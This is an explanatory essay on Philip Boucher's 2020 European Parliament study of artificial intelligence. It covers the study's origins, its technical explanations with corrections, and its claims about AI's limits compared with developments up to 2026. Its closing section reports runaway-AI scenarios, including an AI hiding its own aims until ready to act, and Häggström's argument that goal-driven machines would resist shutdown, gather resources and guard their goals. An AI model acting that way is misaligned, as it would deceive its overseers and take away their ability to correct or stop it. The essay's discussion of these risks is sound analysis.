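# Philip Boucher's 2020 study of artificial intelligence for the European Parliament

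## Why the European Parliament published a guide to AI in June 2020

The study *Artificial intelligence* is a guide to AI for the Members and staff of the European Parliament. Philip Boucher (2020) wrote it, and the Parliament's research service published it in June 2020 as study PE 641.547. He explains how the main AI techniques work, describes the benefits and problems of their use, and lists more than 100 possible measures without recommending any. Ten months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law that became the AI Act, so the study is a good record of what a legislator could read about AI just before the EU began to legislate. Readers in 2026 can also check its account of what AI could not do against current systems, and its list of measures against the law the EU passed.

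The three main chapters cover the questions in the subtitle: how AI works, why it matters and what people can do about it. In the first, Boucher sorts AI into "waves": symbolic AI, in which programs follow rules that human experts write; machine learning, in which a program finds its own rules from data or trial and error; and speculative AI, which did not exist in 2020 and might never exist. In the second, he separates the problems of existing AI from those of speculative AI. In the third, he lists possible measures under the headings of policy, technology and society. He comes nearest to giving advice in his five closing messages. First, the term "AI" has become an obstacle to useful debate. Second, algorithms are subjective, because they learn the biases of the societies that produce their data. Third, AI is a means to other ends, so people should start from a problem and then look for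 a tool. Fourth, AI might fall short of its promises. Citizens already notice its effects on jobs and privacy, but the gains in health and wealth remain hard to see. Fifth, Europe should run "its own AI race", with a say for citizens, room for smaller companies, and safeguards for European values and EU law.

### STOA and the research service

Boucher wrote the study for the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a body of Members of the European Parliament that commissions studies of new technology. The Panel is known as STOA, after its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. It began as an 18-month pilot project in March 1987 and became permanent in September 1988. According to STOA's *History and mission*, the Panel has 27 Members, nominated by eleven of the Parliament's standing committees, and its tasks include identifying "options for the best courses of action".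 This helps explain why Boucher filled a chapter with options and left the choice to the politicians. Eva Kaili, a Greek social democrat, chaired the Panel when the study came out, having been re-elected the previous October (Kuljanic and Millar, 2019).

Boucher worked in the Scientific Foresight Unit of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. The unit runs STOA's projects for the Members, who do not do the research themselves.

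Parliamentary committees and individual Members propose topics. The Panel considers each subject's relevance to the Parliament's work, its scientific interest, its strategic importance and the availability of scientific evidence on it, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary offices for technology assessment. The Panel can accept a proposal, change it, merge it with another or turn it down. Outside contractors then usually help to prepare the study. For example, Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues at the University of the West of England drafted STOA's study of AI ethics.

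Boucher completed his study quickly and in-house. EPTA's project record, *Artificial intelligence*, dates the work from March to June 2020. By comparison, STOA's study of the liability of online platforms ran from February 2020 to February 2021, according to STOA's annual report (STOA, 2022).

According to a disclaimer at the front, the study is background material for Members and staff of the Parliament, its author is solely responsible for the content, and no opinion in it represents an official position of the Parliament. Anyone quoting the study is therefore quoting Boucher rather than the European Parliament, which takes positions through resolutions and legislative votes that Members first debate and amend.

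Boucher's influence on the law is harder to establish. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) later credited STOA with a "crucial role" in shaping the EU's AI rules, but the Service itself runs STOA. EPTA notes that legislation seldom quotes studies and that policymakers consult many sources on any topic. A resemblance between an option in the study and an article of the AI Act would therefore not be enough to show that one led to the other.

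### Boucher's earlier papers

Boucher mentions that he trained as an AI programmer around 2005, when teachers still presented image and speech recognition as a matter of writing down expert rules. To find a cat in a photograph, a program searched pixel by pixel for lines that looked like edges, then compared the outlines with templates of cats. By 2020 machine learning had largely replaced such programs, so he was explaining to legislators how the field had abandoned much of what he had learned as a student.

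Boucher had also written an introduction of this kind before. His 2017 paper for the European Parliament, *How blockchain technology could change our lives*, began by defining a blockchain plainly as a shared list of transactions. It then described the likely effects and policy issues in each of eight areas where people expected the technology to matter.

Much of the AI study draws on two briefings that Boucher published in March 2019. One of them, *How artificial intelligence works* (2019), is a ten-page forerunner of the technical chapter. It already includes the three waves, and the 2020 study repeats many of its explanations with small changes, such as replacing a program that learns backgammon with one that learns chess.

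Boucher's companion briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019), is the forerunner of the study's chapter on benefits and problems. It describes a balance between two errors, underuse and overuse. Underuse means that society misses benefits AI could bring. Boucher's example is health screening, where the United States and China have more medical records to train on than any single EU country, though a country may restrict access to such records for good ethical reasons. Overuse means that people rely on AI for tasks it does badly, or rely on it so much that they lose their own skill. For this he cites the 2009 crash of flight AF447, in which 228 people died after the automated flight controls malfunctioned and the pilots could not take over smoothly.

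The study adds a chapter of options, which neither briefing has. The chapter takes up 28 of the 60 pages before the references and has seven themes under each of its three headings. Some of the options grew out of passing remarks in the briefings. Boucher ended the second briefing, in 2019, with the worry that enforcing "red lines", for instance against fully autonomous weapons, might drive developers underground or to countries unwilling to enforce a ban. He returned to this worry in a 2020 option, "Consider moratoriums carefully", where he separates temporary restrictions from permanent bans and adds that both depend on wide consensus and trust. Reusing the briefings probably also explains how one author could finish the study in four months.

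### Brussels in the first half of 2020

AI was moving up the EU's agenda when the project began. On 13 February 2020 the STOA Panel adopted its priorities for the parliamentary term and put AI and other disruptive technologies first. That month the Commission also published a white paper on AI, a policy document that sets out ideas for legislation. The Commission leaned towards new rules aimed mainly at high-risk uses of AI, and it opened a public consultation. Boucher (2020) announced the study on the Parliament's research blog on 26 June, in *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*. He called it timely because the consultation had just closed and the Parliament had just voted to create a special committee on AI.

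Members of the European Parliament were drafting their own proposals on AI without waiting for the Commission. *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, a news item in the European criminal law journal eucrim, lists five texts that were before parliamentary committees in May and June 2020. Axel Voss had drafted recommendations on who should pay when AI causes harm. Stéphane Séjourné was working on intellectual property, and Gilles Lebreton on international law and military uses. Ibán García del Blanco went furthest, drafting a whole EU regulation on ethical principles and proposing a European agency for AI and a European certificate of ethical compliance. Tudor Ciuhodaru, who dealt with policing and criminal justice, wanted compulsory audits and a moratorium on facial recognition for law enforcement. Boucher's options also include liability, new institutions and moratoriums, and his study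 added a neutral reference for comparing them.

Setting up the special committee on AI took months of bargaining. Early in the year, Agence Europe reported that the committee was not to encroach on standing committees already active on AI. The leaders of the political groups reached agreement on 11 June and refused the liberal group Renew Europe's request to extend the committee's remit to digital business, according to Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*. The European Parliament then adopted its *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. It did so on 18 June, according to MediaLaws' *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*.

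The committee had 33 members and a term of 12 months. It was to study the effects of AI on the EU economy, in fields from employment to defence, and the strategies of countries outside the EU. It would then send the standing committees an evaluation of common EU goals, with the white paper as one of its starting points. Its role was to advise, and the standing committees kept the legislative work. At its first meeting, the members elected the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache as chair, according to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*. He later became one of the two Members who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act.

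A general guide suited politicians who were about to spend a year on the subject. STOA had published more than 20 works on AI and its applications in two years, most of them about particular uses or problems. Kuljanic and Lipp (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is revolutionising our future*, presented Boucher's study as the overview to read before the others.

### What counts as AI

Boucher borrowed his definition of AI from a Commission policy statement of April 2018 because he did not want to add another to the many in circulation. It describes AI as systems that show "intelligent behaviour", meaning that they examine their surroundings and then act, at least partly on their own, in pursuit of particular goals. The definition places no limit on method. It is also somewhat circular, since it explains artificial intelligence by intelligent behaviour without saying what that is. Boucher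 says some thermostats use symbolic AI, and a thermostat does measure its surroundings and act on them to reach a goal.

He accepts this breadth but argues that it spoils the debate. People use "AI" for simple advisory programs, for complex systems that automatically carry out decisions about individuals, and for machines that nobody has built. His examples in the 2019 briefings were a tool that helps doctors find cancer and self-replicating robots that might threaten humanity centuries from now. Someone who calls AI dangerous and someone who calls it harmless can both be right if they mean different things, so a legislator who hears both learns little about what to regulate.

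Boucher recommends different terms for different audiences. For the general public, "AI" is likely to remain the best word. He advises specialists to avoid it where they can and say "machine learning", which is usually what they mean, or better still, name the application, as in "machine learning tools for medical diagnostics". He asks for even more precision about facial recognition, distinguishing verification, which checks one face against one person's data, as when a phone unlocks; identification, which looks for individuals among many faces; and classification, which estimates traits such as age or mood. He also wants less debate about whether a machine is intelligent and more about its error rate, its effects and who bears them.

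Boucher also worries about metaphors, especially the AI "race". It implies a single technology with one finishing line and one winner, and it pushes participants to copy whoever seems to be ahead. Yet three pages later he tells Europe to run its own AI race. The word "own" softens the metaphor, but he still uses it soon after warning against it, which shows how hard the habit is to break.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a practical test of Boucher's advice because a law needs a boundary that courts can apply. The Act keeps the umbrella term and defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The definition does not use the word "intelligent" and instead distinguishes AI systems from other software by their ability to infer. The Act's preamble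 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. A simple thermostat is therefore excluded, and so, most likely, is the basic tax calculator that Boucher gives as a good use of symbolic AI. Programs that draw inferences from expert knowledge can still be covered.

Within that general definition, the lawmakers did much of what Boucher had recommended to specialists, which was to name tools by their application. They defined biometric verification, identification and categorisation separately, and the distinction has legal consequences. The Act's high-risk list for biometrics includes remote identification but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Boucher's advice works less well for the large models that came after 2020, because it assumes that each tool has one main application. The same model may now read a scan, write software and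 draft a contract, so the lawmakers needed another broad term, "general-purpose AI model".

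## How the study explains the AI of its day

Boucher covers the AI techniques in use in 2020 in twelve pages, without equations, and explains most of them with everyday examples such as a tax bill or a photograph of a cat. Most of the account agrees with standard technical sources, but his description of how a neural network learns is weak. He never mentions the numbers that training changes, and the search method he describes is far slower than the one engineers use.

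### Rules written by experts

A symbolic program follows instructions in an "if-then-else" format. In a program that gives medical advice, a doctor might write a rule that if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, the program recommends hospital; otherwise, it asks about the next symptom. All the expertise comes from the doctor, but people can read the rule behind a recommendation they doubt, correct it, or add a clause when medical knowledge changes.

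Boucher shows the limits of this method by comparing tax with medicine. Tax rules are strict, stay fixed for the tax year and apply to clear quantities such as income, so tax experts and programmers can write them down. Doctors, however, deal with symptoms that interact and knowledge that keeps growing. Every medical rule needs exceptions, and Boucher thinks even millions of rules could not capture all that a doctor knows.

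Simple rules also rely on yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a patient has a fever, perhaps with 37 °C as the dividing line. Fuzzy logic replaces the yes or no with a truth value between 0 and 1, so a program can treat a patient as a borderline case and take age or the time of day into account. Engineers have used fuzzy logic in cameras that adjust their own settings and in programs that trade stocks.

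In his executive summary, Boucher mistakenly describes the truth values of fuzzy logic as "levels of confidence about a situation". A truth value of 0.6 for fever means that the patient is somewhat feverish, and a doctor with a good thermometer can be quite certain of that. The difference affects the arithmetic. If "fever" has the value 0.6 and "cough" 0.8, then under a common rule given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, "fever and cough" takes the smaller value, 0.6. If the numbers were probabilities, the answer could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how often the two symptoms occur together. The same encyclopedia's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* rules out reading degrees of truth as probabilities for this reason. Boucher explains the point correctly in the chapter itself, and his fever example there is better than the one in his 2019 briefing, where he scored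 how far patients "might have a certain illness".

### From pixels to an answer

Most of Boucher's account of machine learning concerns neural networks. His example is a program that decides whether a photograph shows a cat. It splits the picture into pixels and sends them to an input layer. Each neuron in the next, "hidden" layer combines several signals into one and passes it on. The output layer produces the final signal, which people interpret as "cat" or "not a cat". "Deep" learning means that the network has at least two hidden layers with many neurons in each.

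Boucher does not explain how a neuron combines its signals. The neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by 512 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons, one for each digit. The network has about 407,000 weights and biases in total. After training, it classified 97% of the test images correctly.

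Boucher's 2019 briefing mentioned weights, as something that one neuron might use and another might not. His 2020 study leaves them out and refers to adjusting "neurons" instead. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to follow the cat example, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what a trained model is, because the weights hold everything the network has learned. A company that publishes a model for others to run publishes its weights, and someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model too.

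His other simplifications about layers are minor. He writes that three hidden layers may in theory be enough for any problem. One layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, according to *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, though the necessary width may be impractical and deeper networks usually work better. Boucher also says that the first layers of Google's image classifiers detect edges and corners, the middle layers detect shapes, and the last layers put the shapes together. This description comes from *Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, who wrote more cautiously that the first layer "maybe" looks for edges or corners.

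### How training changes a network

To train the cat network, engineers need labelled data, meaning pictures that people have already marked as showing a cat or not. Email users supply labels when they mark a message as spam. Boucher cites Google's 2015 figure that Gmail misfiled 0.05% of wanted emails and says this comes to about two a month for an average user. Both figures can be right only if the average user receives about 4,000 wanted emails a month, which seems high.

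The error is the gap between the network's output and the label, and training reduces it in small steps. Boucher describes a landscape in which each point is a possible version of the network and the height of the ground is its error. A hiker in fog, who can see only one metre in each direction, tries to reach the lowest point by finding the steepest way down, taking a step and looking again. This method is called gradient descent, and the size of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate.

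Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0.5, and the correct answer for an input of 2 is 3. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope, which measures how fast the error changes as the weight changes, is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. It is negative, so a larger weight will reduce the error. The new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the slope.

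With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.3, the output is 2.6 and the error is only 0.16. With a rate of 0.3, the weight rises by 2.4 to 2.9, the output is 5.8 and the error grows to 7.84. The hiker has jumped across the valley and landed higher on the other side, and another step at the same rate would take the error above 15. Boucher warns only that a fast learner "might miss important features", but too high a rate can also make the error grow with each step.

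He makes a bigger mistake in explaining how the hiker finds the steepest way down. In his account, the program tries "a few different kinds of adjustment", calculates the error for each and keeps the best. A program can search like this, but to test a change in every weight of the digit network it would need about 407,000 runs for each training image. Back propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams set out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), needs one pass forwards and one backwards. The forward pass gives the output and the error, and the backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight.

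If a second connection, with a weight of 1, follows the one in the example, the output is still 1 and the error still 4. The backward pass starts at the output, where the error changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. The program multiplies this rate by the signal that reached the second connection, 1, to get the slope for the second weight, −4. To get the slope for the first weight, it multiplies the same rate by the second weight, 1, and the original input, 2, which gives −8. The program calculates the rate once and uses it for both slopes. In a large network, this reuse saves almost all the work.

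Boucher says that the correction runs backwards from the output layer because this layer has "a stronger influence over the results". In fact, it runs backwards because the slopes in earlier layers depend on those in later ones. This is the most misleading of his simplifications because it makes training look like guessing and checking. A reader who pictures it that way will find it hard to see how anyone could train a network with billions of weights.

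The hiker analogy also overstates the danger of dead ends. Boucher warns that the search can stop in a ditch, a "local optimum" where every small step leads upwards although lower ground lies elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this danger but found that their networks very rarely got stuck in a local optimum much worse than the best solution. They met the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. A hiker can move in two dimensions, whereas the digit network has about 407,000, one for each weight or bias, and the extra dimensions offer ways around obstacles. Boucher notes that real landscapes have millions of dimensions, but he attributes this to the number of neurons rather than the number of weights and biases.

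Boucher's claim that hidden layers let a network form more abstract ideas of a problem is better supported. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network completed the other four correctly. Its hidden neurons had come to represent categories that nobody had programmed. One separated the English from the Italians, another recorded a person's generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family.

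### Evolution, rewards and forgeries

Boucher illustrates evolutionary training, which does not require gradients, with an engineer who creates 100 random neural networks and makes them play chess against each other. They all play badly, but the less bad ones win. The engineer's program deletes the worst networks, combines layers from the survivors to make new ones, and adds random changes, or mutations. The networks play better over successive generations. Too little mutation produces no new solutions, while too much makes the new networks play as badly as the first generation.

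Boucher says the evolutionary method works without human expertise, labelled games or even access to the rules. The last claim goes too far. He explains two pages later that the engineer has to make sure the output counts as a legal move, and some program must also decide who has won, so the rules are built into the software around the networks even if the networks may not contain them. He also illustrates the surprising strategies that evolution can produce with a documentary about AlphaGo, a program that learned Go from human games and self-play, not by evolution. He presents evolution and gradient descent side by side as two significant techniques, so a reader would not learn that engineers train nearly all large networks by gradient descent.

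In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives feedback and keeps scores for how well each action works under each condition. A driving program might learn that braking scores well before a sharp bend and badly on an empty motorway. Boucher compares this process to a child learning to walk. He describes it as similar to gradient descent except that it needs no labelled data prepared in advance. Engineers often combine the two, using rewards in place of labels and gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the program earns more reward. Boucher mentions this combination, "deep reinforcement learning", only in passing, and his comparison with gradient descent makes the two methods look like alternatives.

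Boucher memorably explains generative adversarial networks as a contest between a forger and a detective. The forger network produces images, and the detective network tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other, until the forger's pictures look convincing. The forger can learn without receiving a real photograph, because training uses the detective's verdicts to measure the forger's error. Boucher connects the technique to deepfakes, including fake pornographic videos of celebrities and fake statements by politicians. His introductory example is weaker. He describes two virtual assistants that book a restaurant table and learn to speak from each other's recordings, and says that the networks interact in "precisely" this way, although the assistants imitate each other rather than compete.

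### Snow and dumbbells

Boucher gives two examples of networks that learned the wrong thing. One is a program that did well on its data at telling wolves from dogs, but did so by checking for snow in the picture. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper about explaining the decisions of AI systems. The researchers deliberately picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to see whether people would notice. Boucher presents the example as a case of poor data, so readers will probably assume the flaw was accidental.

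The researchers showed ten of the program's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken courses in machine learning. Ten students trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the students which parts of each picture had led to the answer. After that, three trusted the program and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small, but the result suggests that even trained people can overlook a fault like this when they see only the answers, which is a stronger point than Boucher's.

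The same paper gives a better example of an accident. A program trained to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% right on test posts from the same collection as its training posts. On web pages from elsewhere it got 57.3% right, not much better than tossing a coin, because it had relied on clues such as authors' names. When the researchers removed many of these clues, its score fell to 88.6% on the original collection but rose to 69% on the web pages. Boucher rightly says that engineers hold back some labelled data for testing, to catch networks that have merely memorised their examples. This safeguard fails when the test data contain the same misleading clues as the training data.

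The dumbbell example comes from a real accident. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and changed the image little by little until their network responded to it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Boucher offers much the same explanation, also tentatively.

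These examples are more useful to a legislator than the details of training because they give a reason to ask where the training data came from and whether anyone has tested the system on data from the place where people will use it. Boucher also explains that engineers choose the data, the number of layers, the learning rate and when to stop training, and that they rely partly on experience and intuition because "there are no objectively correct formulas". People make these choices, so a law can require them to record and justify what they chose.

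### The missing transformer

Translation is Boucher's clearest example of the move from rules to data. Symbolic translation programs largely failed because their rules became too cumbersome. Later programs combined groups of words from texts that experts had already translated, including European Parliament documents. By 2020, the best tools used the same texts to train neural networks.

Boucher does not describe the design of those networks or mention the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* as a better way to translate. Earlier language networks typically processed a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a running summary. A transformer compares the words of a passage directly with one another and calculates how much each should affect the interpretation of the others. During training it can make these comparisons in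 parallel, which suits modern chips and makes it practical to train on far more text.

Nearly all of today's language models use some form of this design. For example, Google's model card *Gemma 4 31B* describes a model in the Gemma 4 family that handles text, images and sound in a single transformer.

Boucher's study is a guide without equations, so it can reasonably leave out the transformer, the network design introduced by Vaswani and colleagues. The omission matters more because Boucher also says that the methods of machine learning "are not particularly new" and that the key factor in recent advances is the growth in data. Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on a standard collection of about 4.5 million English and German sentence pairs. Their larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier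 system, and needed only about 30% as much computation to train. The gain came from the new design rather than more data, so a legislator who relied on Boucher's explanation would have focused on the supply of data and paid too little attention to new methods and computing power.

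## What the study said AI could not do, and what happened by 2026

Boucher told legislators in June 2020 that AI systems recognise patterns without understanding them, that their skills transfer poorly to other tasks, and that they need far more examples than people do. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can act intelligently across a wide range of tasks, would require "one or more substantial paradigm shifts". Since then, skills have transferred between tasks much further than he expected. Researchers still disagree about whether the systems understand anything and how far off AGI is.

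### Kings, queens and understanding

Boucher relies mainly on word vectors to argue that machines lack understanding. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a program adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. In a simplified version with two numbers, one for royalty and one for maleness, "king" might be (0.9, 0.8), "man" (0.1, 0.8) and "woman" (0.1, 0.2). King minus man plus woman then gives (0.9, 0.2), which is about where "queen" should be. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

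The trick is less impressive than it looks. The program answers with the word whose vector is nearest to the result, but programmers usually bar it from answering with any of the three words in the question. Without that rule, the answer is often "king" again, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020).

Boucher says that a tool using word vectors "does not know what a monarchy is". He says it can link "patient" with "cancer" without understanding what either means to people, and he thinks it could be dangerous to trust a system that only behaves as though it understands. His argument is fair about word vectors but is weaker evidence about the language models that followed, because a word vector gives "bank" the same numbers whether the sentence is about rivers or money, while a transformer recalculates them from the rest of the passage.

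Bender and Koller made a stronger version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), published weeks after Boucher's study. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns the patterns in their messages. It can imitate one of them in small talk. But when the other is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never seen a stick or a bear. They concluded that text alone is not enough to learn meaning.

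Li, Hopkins and colleagues found evidence on the other side in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The researchers could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal signals, and when they altered those signals, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. So a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence can form a working model of what the sequence describes. Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, though, so the result may not extend to illness or monarchy.

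Boucher combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the machine has no internal model of the things words refer to. The Othello experiment is evidence against this as a general rule. The second is that the machine has no experience of illness or grief, which no test of its answers can settle.

### One model, many tasks

Brown, Mann and colleagues posted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020, a few weeks before Boucher's study came out. The paper described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights from the company OpenAI. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of a text, the same task as a phone's predictive text, which Boucher calls "quite simple".

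GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do sums, although nobody had trained it separately for each task. A user wrote a few solved examples, then a new problem, and the model continued the text without any change to its weights. With examples to follow, it got practically all two-digit additions right, but only about 80% of three-digit ones and about 25% of four-digit ones.

Working with text, GPT-3 also came close to the "contextual" AI that Boucher had placed in his speculative third wave. Such AI would recognise a new animal from two or three photographs by drawing on wider knowledge of how animals move and look.

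He was right, however, that machines need more examples than people during training, though his comparison does not hold when a trained model is given a new task. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained GPT-3 on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. They used about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023).

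METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures these abilities by the length of the tasks that models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

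A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. The tasks used to measure it are mostly in software, and a model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon. Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which helps explain why coding and mathematics have improved fastest.

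Boucher's doubts about creativity have also held up worst in mathematics. He wrote that AI systems cannot create or imagine things as people do every day, and that an impression of creativity fades once people see the procedure behind it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

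The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. None of these checks depends on trusting Claude or on deciding whether it understands prime numbers. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, though someone may still deny that the work was creative in a human way.

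### Paradigm shifts and forecasts

Boucher did not expect AGI to come from the methods of 2020, so he described other routes. One was brain emulation, a digital copy of a human brain with its 86 billion neurons and about 150 trillion connections. Researchers had produced only incomplete models of mouse brains, which ran much slower than real time. Another route was to breed neural networks in a vast simulated world and select them purely for intelligence, without waiting for bodies to grow and age. Boucher doubted that these networks would be much use to people, because without bodies or human society they would face different problems and might solve them in ways nobody could relate to.

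Boucher also discusses quantum computers. He wrongly says that if one combination in a trillion is right, a quantum computer can check all of them "in a single operation". It can hold all trillion candidates in one combined state, but reading that state produces one candidate at random, so the chance of getting the right one is still one in a trillion.

In *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (1996), Lov Grover showed how to improve the odds. Each step of his algorithm turns the combined state slightly towards the right answer. With a trillion candidates, each step turns the state about two millionths of a radian, and it has to make a quarter turn, about 1.57 radians. That takes roughly 800,000 steps, while an ordinary computer would need half a trillion checks on average.

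None of these routes produced the leading models of 2026. Companies built them by training neural networks on ordinary chips, with far more computing power and a lot of reinforcement learning. Whether this counts as the paradigm shift Boucher thought necessary depends on what a paradigm shift has to change.

If a wave is defined by its method, language models look like an extension of Boucher's second wave. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 by keeping most of GPT-2's design and giving it more than 100 times as many weights. But people now use AI very differently. Engineers used to train or retrain a network for each task, whereas anyone can now give a general model a new task in plain words. Boucher defined "narrow" AI as intelligent only in specific niches such as chess, and that definition does not fit these models.

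Boucher was writing about techniques, so language models seem closer to what he meant by an extension than to a new paradigm. If so, he was wrong that skills could not carry over without a new paradigm, though he may yet be right that AGI needs one. If language models count as a new paradigm, that paradigm had already begun when he published, and he did not mention it.

Boucher took his dates from a survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014). They asked experts when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave a 50% chance by about 2045 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 170 of the 549 people they approached replied, and those most interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Boucher noted that some people thought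 Bostrom too optimistic about the speed of progress, but added that Bostrom had predicted a Go program might beat the world champion within ten years, and one did so within three.

Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI will surpass human experts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median answers, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

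The AI Futures Project gives the earlier date even though its milestone looks harder, so different definitions do not explain the gap. It also published six months later, after a year of rapid change. But the main reason for its early date is evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is directly relevant to the most extreme scenario in Boucher's study.

### Runaway AI

In that scenario, AI takes control of its own development and people can no longer stop it. Boucher describes two versions. In one, the AI could form its own aims and hide them until it is ready to act. In the other, it could pursue the aim people gave it so relentlessly that a careless order to make paperclips ends with all matter on Earth turned into paperclips. "Today's AI presents no such risks," he writes.

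He still thinks legislators should consider such scenarios, because even very unlikely ones deserve some preparation if the consequences are serious enough, and imagining extremes can help people decide what they want from the technology. But he warns that dramatic scenarios get more attention than their likelihood justifies.

Boucher takes the paperclip example from a chapter by Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, but leaves out most of the argument. The chapter grew out of a STOA workshop in October 2017, where Häggström and three other speakers discussed whether optimism about AI was rational. STOA published the speakers' essays as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), and Boucher described the event in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (2018).

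The speakers disagreed sharply, as the Spanish edition also shows (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, 2018). Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, thought runaway AI was a fantasy. In his experience, every new algorithm solved one problem and then stopped improving, and intelligence grew only when people kept setting it harder challenges. Häggström replied that the human brain already runs something like an open-ended problem-solving program. He argued that it took dogmatic faith to be certain that researchers would never find another.

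Häggström then asked what a machine much cleverer than people would do. He argued that intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals, so it can serve almost any goal, including a silly one. Most goals would also give the machine a reason to avoid being switched off, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its original goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to switch to protecting ecosystems by comparing how many paperclips each goal would produce, so it would keep the paperclip goal. Häggström thought the danger plausible enough to start work early, because giving machines the right goals might take decades, but he did not predict a catastrophe.

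His argument suggests that Boucher's reassurance described what AI could do in 2020 and could become outdated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI can speed up its own development. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

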